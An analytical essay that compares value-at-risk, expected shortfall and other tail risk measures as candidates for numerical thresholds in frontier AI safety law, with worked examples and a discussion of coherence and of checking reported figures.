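# Which tail risk measure should frontier AI safety thresholds use, and can it be backtested?

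## Risk thresholds, safety cases and the distribution of harm

A tail risk measure summarises the worst possible losses from an activity in one number. Banks use two such measures. Value-at-risk is the loss that a bank expects to exceed only rarely, for example on one trading day in a hundred. Expected shortfall is the average loss on those rare days. Regulators based their rules for trading losses on value-at-risk in the 1990s and later moved to expected shortfall, despite the objection that forecasts of it are hard to check against actual losses.

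Governments that regulate artificial intelligence now face a version of the same choice. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models, and the harms from it that most worry governments are rare and very large: a terrorist building a biological weapon with a model's help, a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, or a model escaping its developer's control. Anyone who wants to keep such risks acceptably low has to decide which number must stay low, but most rules now in force or under discussion contain no such number.

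### Losses and their distributions

A loss, or harm, is the amount of damage over a stated period in a stated unit, such as deaths or dollars per year. Future losses are uncertain, so risk analysts treat loss as a random quantity. Its probability distribution gives the chance of each possible amount.

Expected harm is the probability-weighted average of all possible losses, so two AI systems can have the same expected harm but very different worst cases. In a hypothetical example, system A causes no deaths in half of all years and 20 deaths in each of the others, while system B causes no deaths in 999 years out of 1,000 and 10,000 deaths in the remaining year. Both cause an average of 10 deaths a year, though most people would want a safety rule to treat them differently.

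Other summaries do distinguish systems A and B. The exceedance probability is the chance that the loss is larger than a stated amount. If that amount is 50 deaths, the probability is zero for system A and one in 1,000 for system B. For a quantile, the analyst instead fixes the probability and finds the corresponding loss. The 0.99 quantile is the smallest amount that the loss stays at or below with a probability of at least 99%. It is 20 deaths for system A and zero for system B, because 99.9% of system B's years pass without any deaths. A rule that capped the 0.99 quantile at 10 deaths would therefore reject system A and allow system B. Raising the level from 0.99 to 0.9995 increases system B's quantile from zero to 10,000 deaths. Value-at-risk is a quantile of this kind.

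Marginal risk is the harm that an AI system adds compared with a stated baseline without it. Criminals broke into computer networks before language models existed, for example, so a model's marginal risk includes only the extra harm they do with its help. The baseline matters a good deal, because a model that looks dangerous compared with a world without AI can look harmless if the baseline includes a rival's equally capable model that is free to download.

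### Compute, capability and risk thresholds

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) contrasts the definitions of risk in two international standards. ISO 31000 defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives, including good effects. ISO/IEC Guide 51 defines it as the probability and severity of harm to people. The paper gives priority to the Guide 51 definition for frontier AI. Under either standard, an organisation should set its criteria for acceptable risk at the planning stage, before it measures anything.

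*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) distinguishes three kinds of threshold by the quantity each one limits.

A compute threshold is a limit on the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The EU's AI Act, for instance, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk once its training takes more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. Developers can measure training compute easily and forecast it before training begins, but it is a very imperfect proxy for danger. Koessler and colleagues would use it only as a first filter to pick out models that deserve a closer look.

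A capability threshold is a limit on what a model can do, such as guiding a novice through making a known pathogen. Capability tracks risk better than compute does, and developers can test for it. But it is still a proxy, because the same capability carries a different risk in a model with strong safeguards than in one anyone can download.

A risk threshold limits the risk itself, in terms of the likelihood and severity of harm. Koessler and colleagues give the example of a limit on marginal risk, which caps how many percentage points a model may add to the chance that cybercriminals cause a given amount of economic damage. A risk threshold can be a single pair of likelihood and severity values or several pairs, with lower permitted probabilities for worse harms. Several pairs limit the shape of the distribution of harm, so a rule of that form could distinguish system A from system B.

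Koessler and colleagues consider risk thresholds ideal in principle, but too unreliable to decide anything alone because nobody can yet estimate AI risk well. They recommend that the company or regulator first choose a risk threshold and then use it to set a capability limit. To find that limit, analysts build a risk model, which maps the paths from an AI system's capabilities to harm, and identify the capability at which the risk would cross the threshold. The risk model also helps them choose safeguards that bring the risk back under the threshold. Koessler and colleagues also warn that a hard limit on estimated risk would give companies a reason to produce low estimates.

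A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a given use. Operators of nuclear plants and offshore oil platforms have long had to write them. The writer starts from a top claim, splits it into smaller claims, and supplies evidence for each. For an AI model, the top claim might be that its release adds less than a one in 10,000 chance per year of an incident that kills more than 50 people. The smaller claims might be that the model cannot help a novice past the hard steps of making a pathogen, that filters catch nearly all requests for such help, and that the company would notice a persistent abuser in time. Without a numerical threshold in the top claim, a reader cannot judge whether the evidence is enough.

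### What present rules limit

California's Senate Bill 53, in force since the start of 2026, is the model for much other American legislation. The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's frontier model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, commits a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades control.

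The definition sets a fairly precise threshold for severity but describes probability only as "foreseeable and material", with no figure attached. A developer that put the chance of disaster at one in 1,000 and another that put it at one in a million could each argue over whether their risk met that description. The definition also gives no time horizon, so a reader cannot tell whether the chance is per year, per model or for all time. Because the severity threshold applies to each incident separately, ten incidents that killed 40 people each would not count, while an incident with 51 deaths and one with five million fall into the same category. The statute does provide a rough baseline for marginal risk by excluding harm from information that is publicly available in much the same form from a source other than an AI model.

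Large developers must publish a framework that describes, among other things, the thresholds they use to decide whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk. The law steers them towards capability thresholds but lets them choose their own. The California Legislature's analysis of the bill noted that it "does not prescribe any particular standards" for these disclosures. The statute also has no procedure aimed at this gap. The state's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer each year, but this requirement does not cover the definition of catastrophic risk.

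Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of New York's RAISE Act in March 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027. It brings some key definitions into line with California's, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The severity threshold is the same as California's, at 50 people or $1 billion. As in California, developers must explain their own approach to catastrophic-risk thresholds, according to the law firm Davis Polk. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found that all the American bills it compared put catastrophe at more than 50 to 100 deaths and $1 billion in damage.

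Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, used the same figures in a draft federal bill that leaked in October 2026. According to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026), the government could block a model only if the risk was foreseeable and imminent, and only if it came from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model's escape from its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court. "Imminent" suggests a time horizon but doesn't specify its length. In a policy framework from earlier that year, described in The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*, the company had instead used the phrase "significant risk of catastrophic harm". A judge may well take "material", "imminent" and "significant" to mean different probabilities, but nobody has specified what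 those probabilities are.

The draft would also make the omission hard to repair. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, points out that the draft would override the California and New York laws and never allow the Commerce Department to set standards for what counts as a safe model. Only Congress could then set a figure. Anthropic has promised to rewrite the draft, but the clause it called "not precise enough" was the one on overriding state law.

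European rules come closer to requiring an estimate. The AI Act calls for risk management that considers both the severity and the probability of harm, and the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, explains how companies that sign it can comply. Signatories undertake to estimate the probability and severity of harm for each systemic risk. They may express the result as a score, a matrix or a probability distribution, in figures or in words, so "unlikely" paired with "high impact" would be enough. To decide whether a risk is acceptable, they define tiers, chiefly in terms of model capabilities, and may add risk estimates. The Code therefore allows companies to report a full distribution of harm but does not require it, and it does not specify which feature of a distribution would have to stay below which limit.

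The companies' own frameworks are similar. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, 16 companies promised to set out thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable. They could define these by capabilities, risk estimates or something else, and most chose capabilities. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025) defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage, which is far above California's threshold. But the framework's own thresholds describe what a model can do, with no probability of severe harm attached. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025) describes several critical capabilities as ones that result in "additional expected harm at severe scale". Expected harm is a risk measure, and "additional" makes it a marginal one, but the framework gives no figure for "severe" and no period over which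 to take the expectation.

None of these texts mentions value-at-risk or expected shortfall. The table lists the texts alongside two limits from older industries, both of which Koessler and colleagues cite.

| Rule | Severity | Probability | Time horizon | Risk measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 and RAISE Act | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | Words only | None | None |
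| Anthropic's draft bill | Same figures | Words only | "Imminent" | None |
| EU Code of Practice | Company's estimate | Company's estimate, in figures or words | None fixed | None |
| OpenAI framework (April 2025) | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars | None | None | None |
| Google DeepMind framework (September 2025) | "Severe scale" | None | None | Expected harm, without a figure |
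| US aviation | Failure that prevents continued safe flight and landing | One in a billion | Flight-hour | Probability of the event |
| UK nuclear | Death of a member of the public | Unacceptable above 1 in 10,000; broadly acceptable below 1 in 1,000,000 | Plant-year | Probability of the event |

The British nuclear limits form a complete threshold by specifying only a harm, two probabilities and a period. When the risk falls between the two probabilities, the operator must reduce it as low as is reasonably practicable, which leaves the regulator some room for judgement while keeping the numerical limits. California's lawmakers have already specified a harm, and would need to add a probability and a period to make a similar rule.

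Such a rule would still not distinguish scattered deaths from a single disaster. Suppose that each of 10,000 people in a town has a one in 100,000 chance per year of dying because of a nearby plant. That could mean scattered deaths, about one every ten years, or a one in 100,000 chance each year of an accident that kills the whole town. Each resident faces the same risk in both cases, so a limit on individual risk alone would treat them alike. A legislature willing to set numerical limits would therefore still have to choose whether to limit the chance of harm exceeding a set level, the average harm, a high quantile of harm, or the average of the worst cases.

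Whichever number a threshold uses, someone has to check whether the reported figure is true. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) describes California's approach as one in which companies design their own risk practices and government bodies verify the companies' claims. SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those that were reasonable and made in good faith. An estimate can meet that standard and still be wrong by a factor of 1,000. If a company reported system B's annual risk as one in a million when it was really one in 1,000, a regulator who watched the system for 50 years would have about a 95% chance of seeing no deaths. After seeing none, the regulator would have almost no grounds for preferring the true figure to the reported one.

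## The candidate risk measures, computed on one example

Suppose an analyst estimates that, in a given year, an AI system has a 0.989 probability of causing no deaths, a 0.01 probability of causing 100 deaths, and a 0.001 probability of causing one million deaths. The numbers are hypothetical, but governments worry about this kind of distribution, where the system usually causes no harm, occasionally causes a serious incident, and very rarely causes a catastrophe. Depending on the measure a legislature picks, the system's risk could be anywhere from zero to one million deaths.

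In the formulas below, L is the loss over the year, P is a probability and E is a probability-weighted average. F(x) is the chance that the loss is x or less. Here, F(0) = 0.989, F(100) = 0.999 and F(1,000,000) = 1. The level α is the share of outcomes below the tail. Bank and insurance rules typically set α at 97.5% or 99% (Liu and Wang, 2020, *A Theory for Measures of Tail Risk*), and the rules for bank loans go up to 99.9%.

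### Exceedance probability and expected harm

The exceedance probability for a stated amount x is

P(L > x) = 1 − F(x).

For 50 deaths it is 0.011 in the example, and for 1,000 deaths it is 0.001.

Expected harm in the example is

E(L) = 0.989 × 0 + 0.01 × 100 + 0.001 × 1,000,000 = 1,001 deaths a year.

The catastrophe contributes 1,000 of those 1,001 deaths. A tenfold error in its estimated probability or size causes a nearly tenfold error in expected harm. But doubling the probability of the 100-death incident adds only one death a year.

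Some AI researchers have based threshold proposals on expected harm. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) uses it for cyberattacks and biological weapons. For each route of attack, the paper multiplies the number of attempts per year by the chance that an attempt succeeds and by the harm per success, then subtracts the same product for a world without AI. Ziosi and colleagues similarly describe the criteria of safety-critical industries as severity times likelihood. Such a product can't distinguish many small harms from one big one, just as it couldn't distinguish systems A and B.

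### Value-at-risk

Value-at-risk (VaR) is the quantile of the loss at level α:

VaR<sub>α</sub>(L) = min{x : F(x) ≥ α}.

Value at risk at the 97.5% level is zero, because 98.9% of years pass without deaths. At both 99% and 99.9% it is 100 deaths, since the probability of 100 or fewer deaths in a year is exactly 99.9%. If the worst outcome were a billion deaths instead of a million, all three figures would stay the same, but expected harm would rise from 1,001 to 1,000,001 deaths a year.

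Sarykalin, Serraino and Uryasev (2008), in *Value-at-Risk vs. Conditional Value-at-Risk in Risk Management and Optimization*, see both an advantage and a danger in ignoring the extreme tail. Analysts' estimates are usually worst there, so a measure that leaves it out is more stable. That is a decent argument for using such a measure on a trading desk, but a weak one for using it in a rule meant to prevent catastrophes.

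The same thing happens in more elaborate models. *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk* (Perrier, 2025) suggests modelling an AI component by taking the known failure record of a comparable machine and adding a small probability ε of an extreme failure. If ε is below 1−α, the machine's ordinary failures set an upper bound on VaR, however bad the extreme ones are.

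A limit on VaR is equivalent to a limit on exceedance probability, because VaR<sub>α</sub> is at most x exactly when P(L > x) is at most 1−α. A system therefore meets the limit "the 99% VaR must not exceed 50 deaths" exactly when it meets the limit "the chance of more than 50 deaths must not exceed 1%". The example fails both, with a VaR of 100 deaths and a 1.1% chance of more than 50 deaths. If California added a maximum probability and a time period to its figure of 50 deaths, the rule would be equivalent to a VaR limit.

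At 99.9%, the VaR of the example is 100 deaths if the definition uses "≥ α", as above, but a million if it uses "> α", as Perrier's formula does. Liu and Wang distinguish these two versions and remark that practitioners often ignore the difference because it rarely matters for their losses.

Banks also use the difference between a high quantile of losses and the mean, which they call unexpected loss. They set money aside for the mean loss and hold capital against the unexpected loss. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (2026) applies this to AI agents. Safeguards that contain an agent take the place of capital and must be large enough to cover the unexpected loss. In the paper's worked example, the 99.9% quantile is 210 times the mean, so the unexpected loss is large. In the three-outcome example, the quantile is 100 deaths and the mean is 1,001, so the unexpected loss is minus 901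 deaths and the formula would require no containment. The paper does say that only prevention works against irreversible harm, and a million deaths would probably count as irreversible.

### Expected shortfall

Expected shortfall (ES) is the average loss over the worst 1−α share of outcomes. As an average of quantiles, it is

ES<sub>α</sub>(L) = 1/(1−α) × ∫<sub>α</sub><sup>1</sup> VaR<sub>u</sub>(L) du.

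At 99%, the worst 1% of outcomes consists of the catastrophe, with probability 0.001, and enough of the 100-death incidents to make up the other 0.009:

ES<sub>0.99</sub> = (0.001 × 1,000,000 + 0.009 × 100) / 0.01 = 100,090 deaths.

At 97.5%, the tail includes both harmful outcomes and some harmless years, so ES is 1,001 / 0.025 = 40,040. At 99.9%, the tail includes only the catastrophe, so ES is a million. If the worst outcome were a billion deaths, all three figures would be about a thousand times larger.

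The calculation at 99% used only nine-tenths of the probability of the 100-death incident. Sarykalin and colleagues call this splitting a probability atom, and looser definitions of ES omit this step. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Calculation of RWA for market risk*, the international standard for banks' trading losses, describes ES in its glossary as the average of all potential losses "exceeding the VaR". Read literally, that definition gives 91,000 deaths at 97.5% and a million at 99%. The literal reading and the formula agree for losses that vary continuously, as trading losses roughly do. They differ when an analyst models harm as a handful of scenarios, as AI risk models often do. In the example, moving the level from 98.9% to 98.91% raises the literal version from 91,000 to a million, but raises ES only from 91,000 to about 91,800.

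"Conditional value-at-risk" can refer to two different measures. Sarykalin and colleagues use it as another name for ES, while *On E-Backtesting* (Oestmann and Dickhaus, 2026) uses it for the literal version. A statute would avoid this ambiguity by including the formula.

ES has a second formula, which Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999), in *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk*, introduced for investors choosing a portfolio:

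ES<sub>α</sub>(L) = min over c of { c + E[max(L − c, 0)] / (1−α) }.

The analyst picks a trial amount c, works out the average excess of the loss over c, multiplies it by 1/(1−α), and adds c back. At 99%, c = 0 gives 100,100, c = 100 gives 100,090, and c = 1,000 gives 100,900. The lowest value over all c is the ES, and the c that produces it is the VaR. At 99.9%, every c between 100 and a million gives the same result, a million, and Rockafellar and Uryasev's rule is to take the smallest such c, 100, as the VaR.

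They proved the formula for continuous losses. In *On the coherence of Expected Shortfall*, Acerbi and Tasche (2002) showed that the formula equals the average of quantiles for any loss with a finite mean, including lumpy ones like the example. The formula is useful in practice for choosing between options. A developer with a few thousand simulated scenarios could search over c and combinations of safeguards at the same time, and find the combination with the lowest ES without first computing a VaR for each.

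ES can also miss growth in the largest possible loss. In *On the Measurement of Economic Tail Risk*, Kou and Peng (2016) construct a series of losses in which the largest loss grows without limit while its probability shrinks, so that ES never changes. Something similar happens if the example's one in 1,000 chance of a million deaths becomes a one in a million chance of a billion deaths, with the rest of that probability going to harmless years. The 99% ES moves only from 100,090 to about 100,100. Adopting ES at this level therefore means treating the two systems as about equally risky, which is a moral judgment as much as a statistical one.

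### Median shortfall, expectiles and the worst case

Kou and Peng would replace ES in bank regulation with median shortfall, the median of the worst 1−α share of outcomes where ES takes the mean. It turns out to be VaR at a higher level:

MS<sub>α</sub>(L) = VaR<sub>(1+α)/2</sub>(L).

The 99% median shortfall is therefore the 99.5% VaR, which is 100 deaths in the example. The 97.5% median shortfall is zero, and the 99.9% median shortfall is a million. Like VaR, median shortfall doesn't depend on how large the losses are beyond a cutoff, but its cutoff is further into the tail than VaR's at the same level.

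Expectiles adapt the mean instead of the quantile. The mean is the number x with the smallest average squared distance from the loss. An expectile gives losses above x a weight of τ and losses below x a weight of 1−τ:

e<sub>τ</sub>(L) = the x that minimises E[ |τ − 1(L < x)| × (L − x)² ],

where 1(L < x) equals one if the loss is below x and zero otherwise. With τ = 1/2 the result is the ordinary mean. In general the minimum lies where

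τ × E[max(L − x, 0)] = (1−τ) × E[max(x − L, 0)].

The expectile for τ = 0.99 is the value x at which the average excess above x is 1/99 of the average distance below it. In the example, x is about 90,165 deaths. *What is the best risk measure in practice?*, a 2013 comparison of standard measures, discusses expectiles because they satisfy the usual conditions on a risk measure and because forecasts of them can be scored against outcomes.

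Expectile and quantile levels are hard to compare. *Estimation risk in conditional expectiles* (Fernandes, Henriques and Mendes, 2026) reports that, for a normal distribution, the 1% quantile is close to the expectile at τ = 0.00145. The paper also states that an expectile always lies below the VaR at the same level, however thick the tail. The three-outcome example contradicts this, because its 99% expectile is 90,165 and its 99% VaR is 100.

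Liu and Wang call a measure a tail risk measure if it depends only on outcomes beyond some quantile. VaR and ES qualify, but expected harm does not. Expectiles don't qualify either, because the harmless years enter the right-hand side of the last formula.

The worst case is the smallest amount the loss is certain not to exceed, min{x : F(x) = 1}, which is also ES at a level of 100%. Here it is a million deaths, and it would still be a million if the probability of that loss were one in a trillion. A limit on the worst case would forbid any system for which nobody could completely rule out disaster.

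| Measure, in deaths unless stated | Worst outcome of one million | Worst outcome of one billion |
|---|---:|---:|
| Probability of more than 50 deaths | 0.011 | 0.011 |
| Expected harm | 1,001 | 1,000,001 |
| VaR, 97.5% | 0 | 0 |
| VaR, 99% | 100 | 100 |
| VaR, 99.9% | 100 | 100 |
| ES, 97.5% | 40,040 | 40,000,040 |
| ES, 99% | 100,090 | 100,000,090 |
| ES, 99.9% | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000,000 |
| Median shortfall, 99% | 100 | 100 |
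| Median shortfall, 99.9% | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000,000 |
| Expectile, τ = 0.99 | about 90,165 | about 90,164,000 |
| Worst case | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000,000 |

### Rare harm makes expected shortfall a multiple of expected harm

The 97.5% ES in the table is exactly 40 (1/0.025) times expected harm, and the same ratio holds for every sufficiently rare harm. The ratio follows from the definitions by simple arithmetic and is not taken from the literature, though a table in Acerbi and Tasche contains the special case of a single possible loss.

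Suppose the loss is never negative and the chance of any loss at all is at most 1−α. Then F(0) is at least α, so VaR<sub>α</sub> is zero, and so is the VaR at every lower level. The average of all the quantiles from 0 to 1 is the expected harm. Since the quantiles below α are all zero, the part of the integral from α to 1 already contains the whole of it:

ES<sub>α</sub>(L) = E(L) / (1−α), if P(L > 0) ≤ 1−α.

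When the chance of any harm is at most 1−α, ES equals expected harm, E(L), divided by 1−α. The divisor is the same for every system, so ES ranks these systems exactly as expected harm does, and capping the 99% ES at 1,000 deaths is the same as capping expected harm at 10 deaths a year. When the chance of harm is greater than 1−α, ES is less than E(L)/(1−α). In the example, the chance of harm is 1.1%, slightly above the 1% limit for the 99% ES, so the ES of 100,090 is just below 100 times expected harm.

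This undercuts the main reason for preferring ES, which is that it is supposed to give extra weight to the tail. System B from the earlier comparison kills 10,000 people in one year out of 1,000. Suppose a system C kills 1,000 people in one year out of 100. Both have an expected harm of 10 deaths a year and a 99% ES of 1,000. System A, with its 20 deaths every other year, has a 99% ES of only 20. At the 99% level, ES therefore separates frequent harm from rare harm, but it can't separate a rare disaster from a rarer and larger one with the same expected harm. Raising the level to 99.9% separates systems B and C, because B's ES rises to 10,000 while C's stays at 1,000.

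VaR is cruder in the same range. A model might have a 0.4% chance per year of an incident that kills 1,000 people. If its developer makes it more widely available and the chance doubles to 0.8%, expected harm and the 99% ES both double, but the 99% VaR stays at zero, so a developer watching only VaR would miss the increase. If the chance doubles again, to 1.6%, VaR jumps to 1,000.

### Horizon, unit and scope

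Whether harm counts as rare depends on how the rule defines the loss, and the time horizon alone can change the answer. If every year independently had the distribution in the example, the same system would have a 99% VaR of zero for a single month, 100 deaths for a year, and slightly over a million deaths for a century.

Scope matters as much. Suppose 20 companies each run one model with the 0.4% chance of 1,000 deaths, and the incidents are independent. Each model has an expected harm of 4 deaths a year and a 99% ES of exactly 100 times that, 400. Across the industry, the chance of at least one incident is about 7.7%, well above 1%. The industry's expected harm is 80 deaths a year, but its 99% ES is about 1,300, far below the 8,000 that multiplying by 100 would give. The formula for rare harm will therefore usually apply when a regulator licenses one model at a time, but it may not when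 a regulator supervises the whole industry.

Cybercrime is clearly outside the rare case because it causes losses every year. Anterola and colleagues use an estimate of about $500 billion in damage a year worldwide, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Losses reported to the FBI alone came to $16.6 billion in 2024. For the worldwide total, the condition therefore fails at any level a regulator might choose, and VaR, ES and expected harm can all rank policies differently. The 90% interval reflects uncertainty about the damage in a typical year, so its endpoints are not the kind of quantiles VaR uses, which also depend on how much the damage varies from year to year.

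Cybercrime can become a rare event again if the unit changes, for instance if a rule counts each incident separately, as California's does. Few cyberattacks cause more than $1 billion in damage, and fewer still kill more than 50 people. If a rule counted only harm from incidents of that size to which one company's model had materially contributed, the loss would probably be zero in most years.

An engineered pandemic is rare by almost any definition. Anterola and colleagues found the evidence too thin to support a numerical threshold for biological risk, but a regulator doesn't need a precise estimate to see which case applies. If the chance that a given model causes a pandemic in a given year is below 1%, its 99% ES for pandemic deaths is 100 times its expected harm. ES gives more information than expected harm only if the level exceeds one minus the chance of a pandemic. If that chance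 is one in a million a year, the level has to be above 99.9999%. At exactly 99.9999%, ES is the average death toll of a pandemic given that one occurs.

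## Coherence and what it requires of a risk measure

For a single system that rarely does harm, the 99% ES is 100 times the expected harm, so the two measures rank such systems alike. VaR behaves differently from both, and the difference matters most when a regulator supervises several systems and wants to know what their separate limits add up to. *Coherent Measures of Risk* (Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues, 1999) sets out four conditions that a risk measure should satisfy, one of which concerns adding risks together, and calls a measure coherent if it satisfies all four. The conditions were designed for financial losses, and not all of the reasons for them apply to deaths.

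### The four axioms

Below, ρ is a risk measure, L and M are two losses, c is a fixed amount and λ is a positive number.

Monotonicity requires that

ρ(L) ≤ ρ(M) if L is at most M in every outcome.

If one system never does more damage than another in any outcome, it must not count as riskier. This rule is as reasonable for deaths as for money, but some familiar formulas violate it. One is the mean loss plus twice the standard deviation, which measures how widely losses vary. A system certain to kill 1,000 people scores 1,000, because its losses don't vary. A system that kills 1,000 people with probability 99% and nobody otherwise scores about 1,189, although it is never worse. Banks' unexpected loss, a high quantile minus the mean, also violates the rule. In the three-outcome example, raising the worst outcome from a million deaths to a billion lowers the unexpected loss from minus 901 to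 minus 999,901.

Translation invariance requires that

ρ(L + c) = ρ(L) + c.

If a bank sets aside $1 million in cash, every possible net loss falls by $1 million, and the translation invariance axiom requires its measured risk to fall by the same amount. The bank can therefore read the risk measure as the amount of cash that would make its position acceptable. Similarly, if an AI system is certain to cause ten extra deaths a year, its measured risk should rise by ten deaths, and a measure that behaves this way has the same unit as the harm. But a risk measure for deaths can't be read as a required reserve, because nobody can set aside lives to offset future deaths.

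Positive homogeneity requires that

ρ(λL) = λρ(L).

At a minimum, this means that switching from dollars to cents multiplies the risk by 100 and changes nothing else. It also means that a loss ten times as large in every outcome is exactly ten times as risky. Applying this rule to deaths is a moral position. A disaster that killed a billion people might destroy the institutions that the survivors depended on, and many people would judge it far more than 1,000 times as bad as one that killed a million. A legislature could express this view by redefining the loss, for instance by counting each death beyond the first million as ten. But weighted deaths would then no longer add up across systems. Two disasters that each killed 800,000 people in the same year would count as 1.6 million weighted deaths if assessed separately and seven million if assessed together.

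Subadditivity requires that

ρ(L + M) ≤ ρ(L) + ρ(M).

In finance, the usual reason for requiring subadditivity is diversification. Two investments seldom have their worst day together, so the risk of holding both should not exceed the sum of their separate risks. Subadditivity also helps regulators, because limits on the parts then imply a limit on the whole. Both reasons apply to deaths, since the deaths from two systems add up. But the axiom covers only L + M, the sum of the losses each system would cause alone. If one AI system finds a software flaw and another exploits it, running both may do more harm than that sum, and the analyst has to count the extra harm as a separate loss.

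| Measure | Monotonicity | Translation invariance | Positive homogeneity | Subadditivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exceedance probability | Yes | No | No | No |
| Expected harm | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| VaR | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Median shortfall | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Unexpected loss | No | No | Yes | No |
| ES | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Expectile, τ of at least 1/2 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
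| Worst case | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Coherence therefore rules out VaR, but it allows expected harm, expectiles and the worst case as well as ES. Liu and Wang proved that every coherent measure that depends only on the tail is at least as large as ES at the same level. So a legislature that wants a coherent tail measure can choose one stricter than ES, but not one more lenient.

Stricter measures can easily lose coherence, though. Liu and Wang give the example of ES plus a multiple of the standard deviation within the tail, which might appeal to a regulator who dislikes unpredictable disasters. Suppose two independent systems each have a 1% chance of killing 1,000 people, and the multiple is ten. Each system scores 1,000, because every outcome in its worst 1% is the same, but the pair scores about 2,005, which is more than the 2,000 that subadditivity allows. The multiple has to be nearly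 ten for this to happen, so the example is more a warning about modifying ES than a practical problem.

### Two systems that each pass

Suppose two AI systems each have a 0.9% chance per year of killing 1,000 people, and they fail independently. Each has a 99.1% chance of causing no deaths, so each has a 99% VaR of zero. The chance that neither fails is 0.991², or about 98.2%. That is below 99%, so the pair has a 99% VaR of 1,000 deaths, although the individual VaRs add up to zero.

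ES doesn't have this problem. For one system it is

ES<sub>0.99</sub> = (0.009 × 1,000) / 0.01 = 900 deaths.

For the pair, the worst 1% of outcomes consists of the double failure, with probability 0.000081, and enough single failures to make up the rest:

ES<sub>0.99</sub> = (0.000081 × 2,000 + 0.009919 × 1,000) / 0.01 ≈ 1,008 deaths.

That is well below the sum of 1,800. If the systems instead share a flaw and always fail together, there is a 0.9% chance of 2,000 deaths. The ES of the pair then rises to exactly 1,800, but its VaR falls to zero.

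| 99% level, in deaths | VaR | ES |
|---|---:|---:|
| One system | 0 | 900 |
| Two systems that never fail in the same year | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Two independent systems | 1,000 | about 1,008 |
| Two systems that always fail together | 0 | 1,800 |

All three pairs have the same expected harm, 18 deaths a year. ES rises as the failures become more closely linked. VaR is lowest for the pair whose failures always coincide, so a company under a VaR limit of 500 deaths could comply by building both products on the same flawed model.

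*Coherent Measures of Risk* also contains a result that explains why ES is subadditive. A coherent measure equals the highest expected harm, or worst case, across a set of scenarios that assign different probabilities to the same outcomes. For the 99% ES, the set contains every reweighting that makes no outcome more than 100 times as likely as the analyst estimated. The 0.9% chance of failure can therefore rise to 90%, and 90% of 1,000 deaths gives an ES of 900. Under any one scenario, the expected harm of the pair is the sum of the two systems' expected harms, and neither of those can exceed that system's own worst case. So the worst case for the pair is at most the sum of the separate worst cases. This reading is also useful when nobody trusts the estimated probabilities, because the 99% ES is the highest expected harm if the analyst has understated the chance of each bad outcome by a factor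 of up to 100.

VaR is subadditive for normally distributed losses, and *Expected Shortfall as a Tool for Financial Risk Management* argues that textbook examples using such losses lead readers to think it always is. The paper's counterexample uses bonds from two rival companies, Nokia and Motorola, and assumes that if one defaults the other won't. The paper also proves that ES is subadditive without making any assumption about the distribution. VaR's failure may seldom matter for ordinary trading losses, which are closer to normal. But AI catastrophe risk resembles the bond and two-system examples, with a small chance of a huge loss and usually no loss at all.

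### Splitting a risk to meet a limit

Suppose a company's AI products carry a 5% chance per year of a disaster that kills 1,000 people. Their 99% VaR is 1,000 deaths. The company then divides the ways the disaster could happen equally among six separately licensed models, so each model has about a 0.83% chance per year of causing it. Each model now has a 99% VaR of zero, although the total risk is unchanged.

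In *The VaR at Risk*, Galichon (2010) proved a general version of this for finance. If a holding company can create as many subsidiaries as it likes, and each must hold capital according to its own VaR, the company can divide its risk among them so that the total capital required is zero. He calls the construction far too stylised to model the 2007–2008 credit crisis.

The same thing can happen without anyone trying to evade a rule. The EU's Code of Practice asks companies to estimate each systemic risk separately. If a model had an independent 0.9% annual chance of causing a 1,000-death disaster in each of four risk categories, the 99% VaR for each category would be zero, but the annual chance of at least one disaster would be about 3.6%.

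With ES, splitting makes the reported total larger. The six licensed models have an ES of about 833 deaths each, or 5,000 in total, compared with 1,000 for the undivided risk. Developers could still use splitting to evade a limit on each model. If the limit were an ES of 900 deaths, the undivided risk would fail and the six models would pass. A regulator therefore has to limit the sum, for example by giving each developer a share of an overall budget. Subadditivity then guarantees that the combined ES stays within the budget however the risks are related, so the regulator doesn't need to know whether the models share a flaw. For the 20 companies in the earlier example, each with an ES of 400 deaths, the combined ES can't exceed 8,000, and it reaches 8,000 only if a shared flaw makes all the models fail at once.

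The guarantee applies to a plain sum, not an average. *Belief at Risk* (Dixon, 2026) proposes a framework for AI agents in finance that includes the 95% ES of their losses and combines risk categories with weights that sum to one. In the four-category example, an equally weighted average of the 99% ES values would give 900 deaths, but the ES of the total is about 1,048.

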